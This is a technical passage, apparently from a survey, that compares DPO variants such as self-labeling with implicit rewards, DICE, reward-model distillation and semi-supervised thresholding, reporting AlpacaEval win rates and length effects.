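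Replacing PPO with DPO doesn't remove the risks of a learned reward. Responses tended to get longer during online training, so Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score. Training on WildChat alone also lowered accuracy on a set of math problems from 47.4% to 35.0%. Mixing in math prompts with checkable answers raised accuracy to 57.3%.

### Letting the policy label its own responses

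Rafailov and colleagues' suggestion that a DPO policy could label new prompts itself would remove the separate reward model too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, tested the idea on prompts that really were new. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a policy with DPO on a small labeled dataset.
2. Have this policy write two responses to each prompt in a new set.
3. Compute the implicit reward of each response, using the original fine-tuned model as the reference, and label the higher-scoring one as preferred.
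4. Run DPO on these pairs, with the current policy as both the starting point and the reference. Then repeat from step 2 with another set of prompts.

It isn't obvious why this should help, because a DPO policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. The policy changes anyway because the reference policy in the DPO loss moves forward each round. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by the implicit reward, and DPO finds the exact optimum. Writing $\pi_i$ for the policy after round $i$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ for the fine-tuned model, the DPO derivation gives

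$$\pi_{i+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_i(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose two responses were equally likely at first and the initial DPO policy chooses one of them 73% of the time. The next round of self-labeling raises this to 88%, and the round after that to 98%. One round has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and two rounds the same effect as dividing it by four. In this idealized case, self-labeling makes the policy act more strongly on the preferences it already has, right or wrong, and adds no information about what people want. Kim and colleagues always label the higher-scoring response as preferred, which should push the policy even further in the same direction.

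Real policies are far from this ideal, and self-labeling considerably improved the policy they trained. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with 2,000 labeled pairs from UltraFeedback, then used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 unlabeled prompts in three rounds. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 7.6% for the fine-tuned model to 9.0% after DPO on the labeled pairs and 15.4% after the three rounds. A DPO policy trained on all of the roughly 60,000 labeled pairs reached only 11.8%.

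In that last comparison, self-labeling did better than training on thirty times as many labels, but the policy with all the labels never trained on fresh responses. The policy also never labeled fresh responses to the original 2,000 prompts in any run, so the contribution of the new prompts is unknown. The final 30,000 prompts don't seem to have added much, since the length-controlled win rate was 16.2% after two rounds, slightly higher than after three.

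The number of labeled pairs still mattered. Two rounds of self-labeling raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points with about 500 labeled pairs and by about 7 points with 2,000 or more. This is consistent with the scorer's accuracy limiting how useful unlabeled prompts are.

### Errors that reinforce themselves

When a policy trains on its own labels, it can turn a small mistake into a large one. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this by giving the opposite label 10% of the loss's weight in the least certain 10% of pairs. To find these pairs, the method approximates a more strongly trained policy by exaggerating the difference between the current policy and its reference, then checks how confident that policy would be in each label. This raised the win rate from 14.4% to 15.4%, so most of the improvement came from the self-labeled pairs.

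Length was harder to control. The average response grew from 901 characters before preference training to 1,802 after DPO and 2,749 after two rounds of self-labeling. A length penalty reduced the last figure to 2,448 but also lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.2% to 14.5%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used stronger controls in a method they call DICE. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the method pairs the best with the worst according to

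$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \alpha|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the length in characters. They choose $\alpha$ so that the preferred and rejected responses have nearly the same average length. Without the penalty, the preferred responses were 1,031 characters longer on average. To guard against bad labels, they also mix the new pairs with pairs from the original preference dataset.

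The starting policy was Zephyr-7B-beta, which had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%. The table shows the win rate after one round.

| Training pairs | No length penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only self-labeled | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| Half self-labeled, half original | 15.9% | 19.0% |

Without either control, self-labeling barely helped. The length penalty made the biggest difference, and mixing in original pairs added little once the penalty was in place. A second round with both controls brought Zephyr's win rate to 20.7%. A Llama 3 policy improved from 18.2% to 27.6% over two rounds. Continuing to train Zephyr on the original pairs instead lowered its win rate to 5.0% by the second round, probably because of overfitting. Chen and colleagues saw no steady improvement from self-labeling beyond three rounds.

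DICE took its prompts from the preference dataset, so its gain of 8 to 9 points required no unlabeled prompts. The starting points differ too much to compare this gain directly with that of Kim and colleagues. Still, DICE's gain shows that self-labeling can help a lot when only the responses are new.

Chen and colleagues also found that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the policy's own responses. An explicit reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback labels agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. But the test favored the implicit reward, because the pairs came from the dataset that DICE had built by choosing the responses with the highest and lowest length-adjusted implicit rewards, so the implicit reward had already separated them clearly. The result therefore may not contradict the evidence that implicit rewards generalize worse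 to new wording. A fairer test would use randomly chosen pairs.

*D2PO* helps explain when self-labeling goes wrong. Singhal and colleagues tried three judges: an explicit reward model, a separate DPO model trained only on true labels, and the policy itself. The first two did about equally well overall. When the policy judged itself, training failed to converge on the noun and arithmetic tasks and did poorly on the target-word task, although it gave the best result on the remaining one. An implicit reward can therefore be a usable judge as long as it doesn't learn from its own labels. But keeping a second DPO model gives up much of the simplicity of self-labeling.

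### Training on responses that already exist

Both approaches so far require the policy to keep writing new responses. It is also possible to score a fixed collection of responses and train on it offline. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, do this by training the policy to copy the reward model's score differences. For a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to any prompt, the loss is

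$$\Big(\big[r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the policy's implicit reward. No label says which response is better, so the prompts can be unlabeled. The reward model can score the whole collection in advance.

The loss takes into account the size of each score difference, which a ranking would discard. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, their scores differ by 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The loss reaches zero when the policy gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 88%, which is also the optimum of the RLHF objective. With only a single label for the pair, the DPO loss would keep falling as that probability approached 100%.

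Fisch and colleagues prove that this agreement with RLHF is general. If the collection covers every relevant prompt and every pair of possible responses, the policy that minimizes the distillation loss over all policies also maximizes the RLHF objective. This is because when the loss is zero everywhere, the implicit reward equals the reward model's score up to a constant for each prompt, which makes the policy the exact solution of the RLHF objective. In principle, an offline direct method can therefore do everything that extended two-stage RLHF does. In practice, no collection comes close to covering all possible responses, so the policy can still develop mistakes that the stored pairs don't include.

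The distillation experiments didn't include unlabeled prompts. They used Reddit summaries and helpfulness data, and the main design reused the preference dataset for distillation. With ordinary labels, distillation did about as well as DPO. When the labels were deliberately skewed toward longer or shorter summaries, distillation did better than DPO, particularly in a cautious version that can draw on several reward models. This is evidence that an explicit reward model makes training more robust, but not that it makes new prompts useful.

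The semi-supervised method of Lee and colleagues, known as SSPO, needs no separate reward model and only one response per prompt. Its score for a response is the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Score the preferred and rejected responses in a batch of labeled pairs.
2. Find the threshold $\delta$ that best separates the two groups, and smooth it over recent batches.
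3. Score a batch of unpaired responses. Treat those above the threshold as good and the rest as bad.
4. Update the policy on both batches, raising the scores of good responses and lowering those of bad ones.

At first, the labeled pairs get all the weight. The unpaired responses gradually take over, which gives the threshold time to become useful.

The guarantee for this threshold is that, with high probability, it lies above the score of every rejected response and below that of every preferred one. This holds only if the two groups' scores are already very far apart. With 611 labeled pairs, a 90% guarantee and the same spread in both groups, the formula requires the average scores to differ by about 8.7 times that spread. With ten times as many pairs, the requirement rises to 9.7 times, because a larger sample tends to include more extreme scores. Plots of the actual scores show substantial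 overlap between the groups early in training.

A single threshold for all prompts is also questionable. The loss on labeled pairs compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. A poor response to a question with a predictable answer could easily score higher than a good response to an open-ended question, and the method would then train the policy to give more of the poor responses.

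Lee and colleagues trained a Mistral model on 611 labeled pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 examples from UltraChat, a dataset for supervised fine-tuning. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 26.7%, compared with 17.0% for DPO on the labeled pairs alone. With 6,113 labeled pairs, the win rates were 30.0% and 18.0%.

Nearly all of this improvement came from the extra responses rather than the threshold. Combining DPO on the labeled pairs with ordinary imitation of every UltraChat response gave win rates of 26.5% and 29.5%. The threshold therefore added half a point at most. UltraChat supplies finished answers as well as prompts, so the experiment shows the value of more good examples to copy. A developer with only a log of users' questions would first have to get answers to them.

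### How the methods compare

The table shows D2PO's online DPO run with a fixed reward model and leaves out its extra rounds of labeling. The AlpacaEval results come from different starting models, so they can't be compared across rows.

| Experiment | Preference labels | Separate reward model | Sampling during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, online DPO | 50,000 | Yes | Two responses per prompt | Ahead of PPO on four toy tasks |
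| Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO | None beyond those behind the existing reward model | Yes | Several responses per prompt | 83.1%, against 75.2% for GRPO |
| Kim and colleagues, self-labeling | 2,000 | No | Two responses per prompt | 15.4%, up from 9.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, self-labeling | About 60,000 | No | 16 responses per prompt | 20.7%, up from 12.7% |
| Fisch and colleagues, distillation | 30,000 | Yes, one or more | None | Similar to DPO, but better with skewed labels |
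| Lee and colleagues, threshold | 611 | No | None | 26.7%, against 26.5% for DPO plus imitation |

Few of these labels came directly from people. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback labels that the two self-labeling projects and Lee and colleagues used, and Fisch and colleagues had a reward model relabel their summaries. So the results are better evidence about extending a limited set of preference labels than about extending human judgment, which is noisier.

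Only online DPO with a separate reward model has been tested against reinforcement learning on the same prompts, and it performed about as well. So PPO is probably not what lets RLHF learn from unlabeled prompts. The other methods have been compared only with direct methods, including versions of DPO that use outside judges. For example, Kim and colleagues' method had a length-controlled win rate of 15.4%, against 11.9% for a version of DPO whose labels came from PairRM, a public reward model trained on about 500,000 pairs. But PairRM was trained on different data, so this doesn't show that a policy can replace a reward model trained on the same labels.

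The small experiment by Lin and colleagues did use the same labels for both, and the explicit reward produced the better policy. Neither side used DICE's length penalty, which accounted for most of the improvement in the Zephyr experiment. Repeating the comparison with the penalty, and adding a PPO run on the same prompts, would show how much of the advantage requires a separate reward model.
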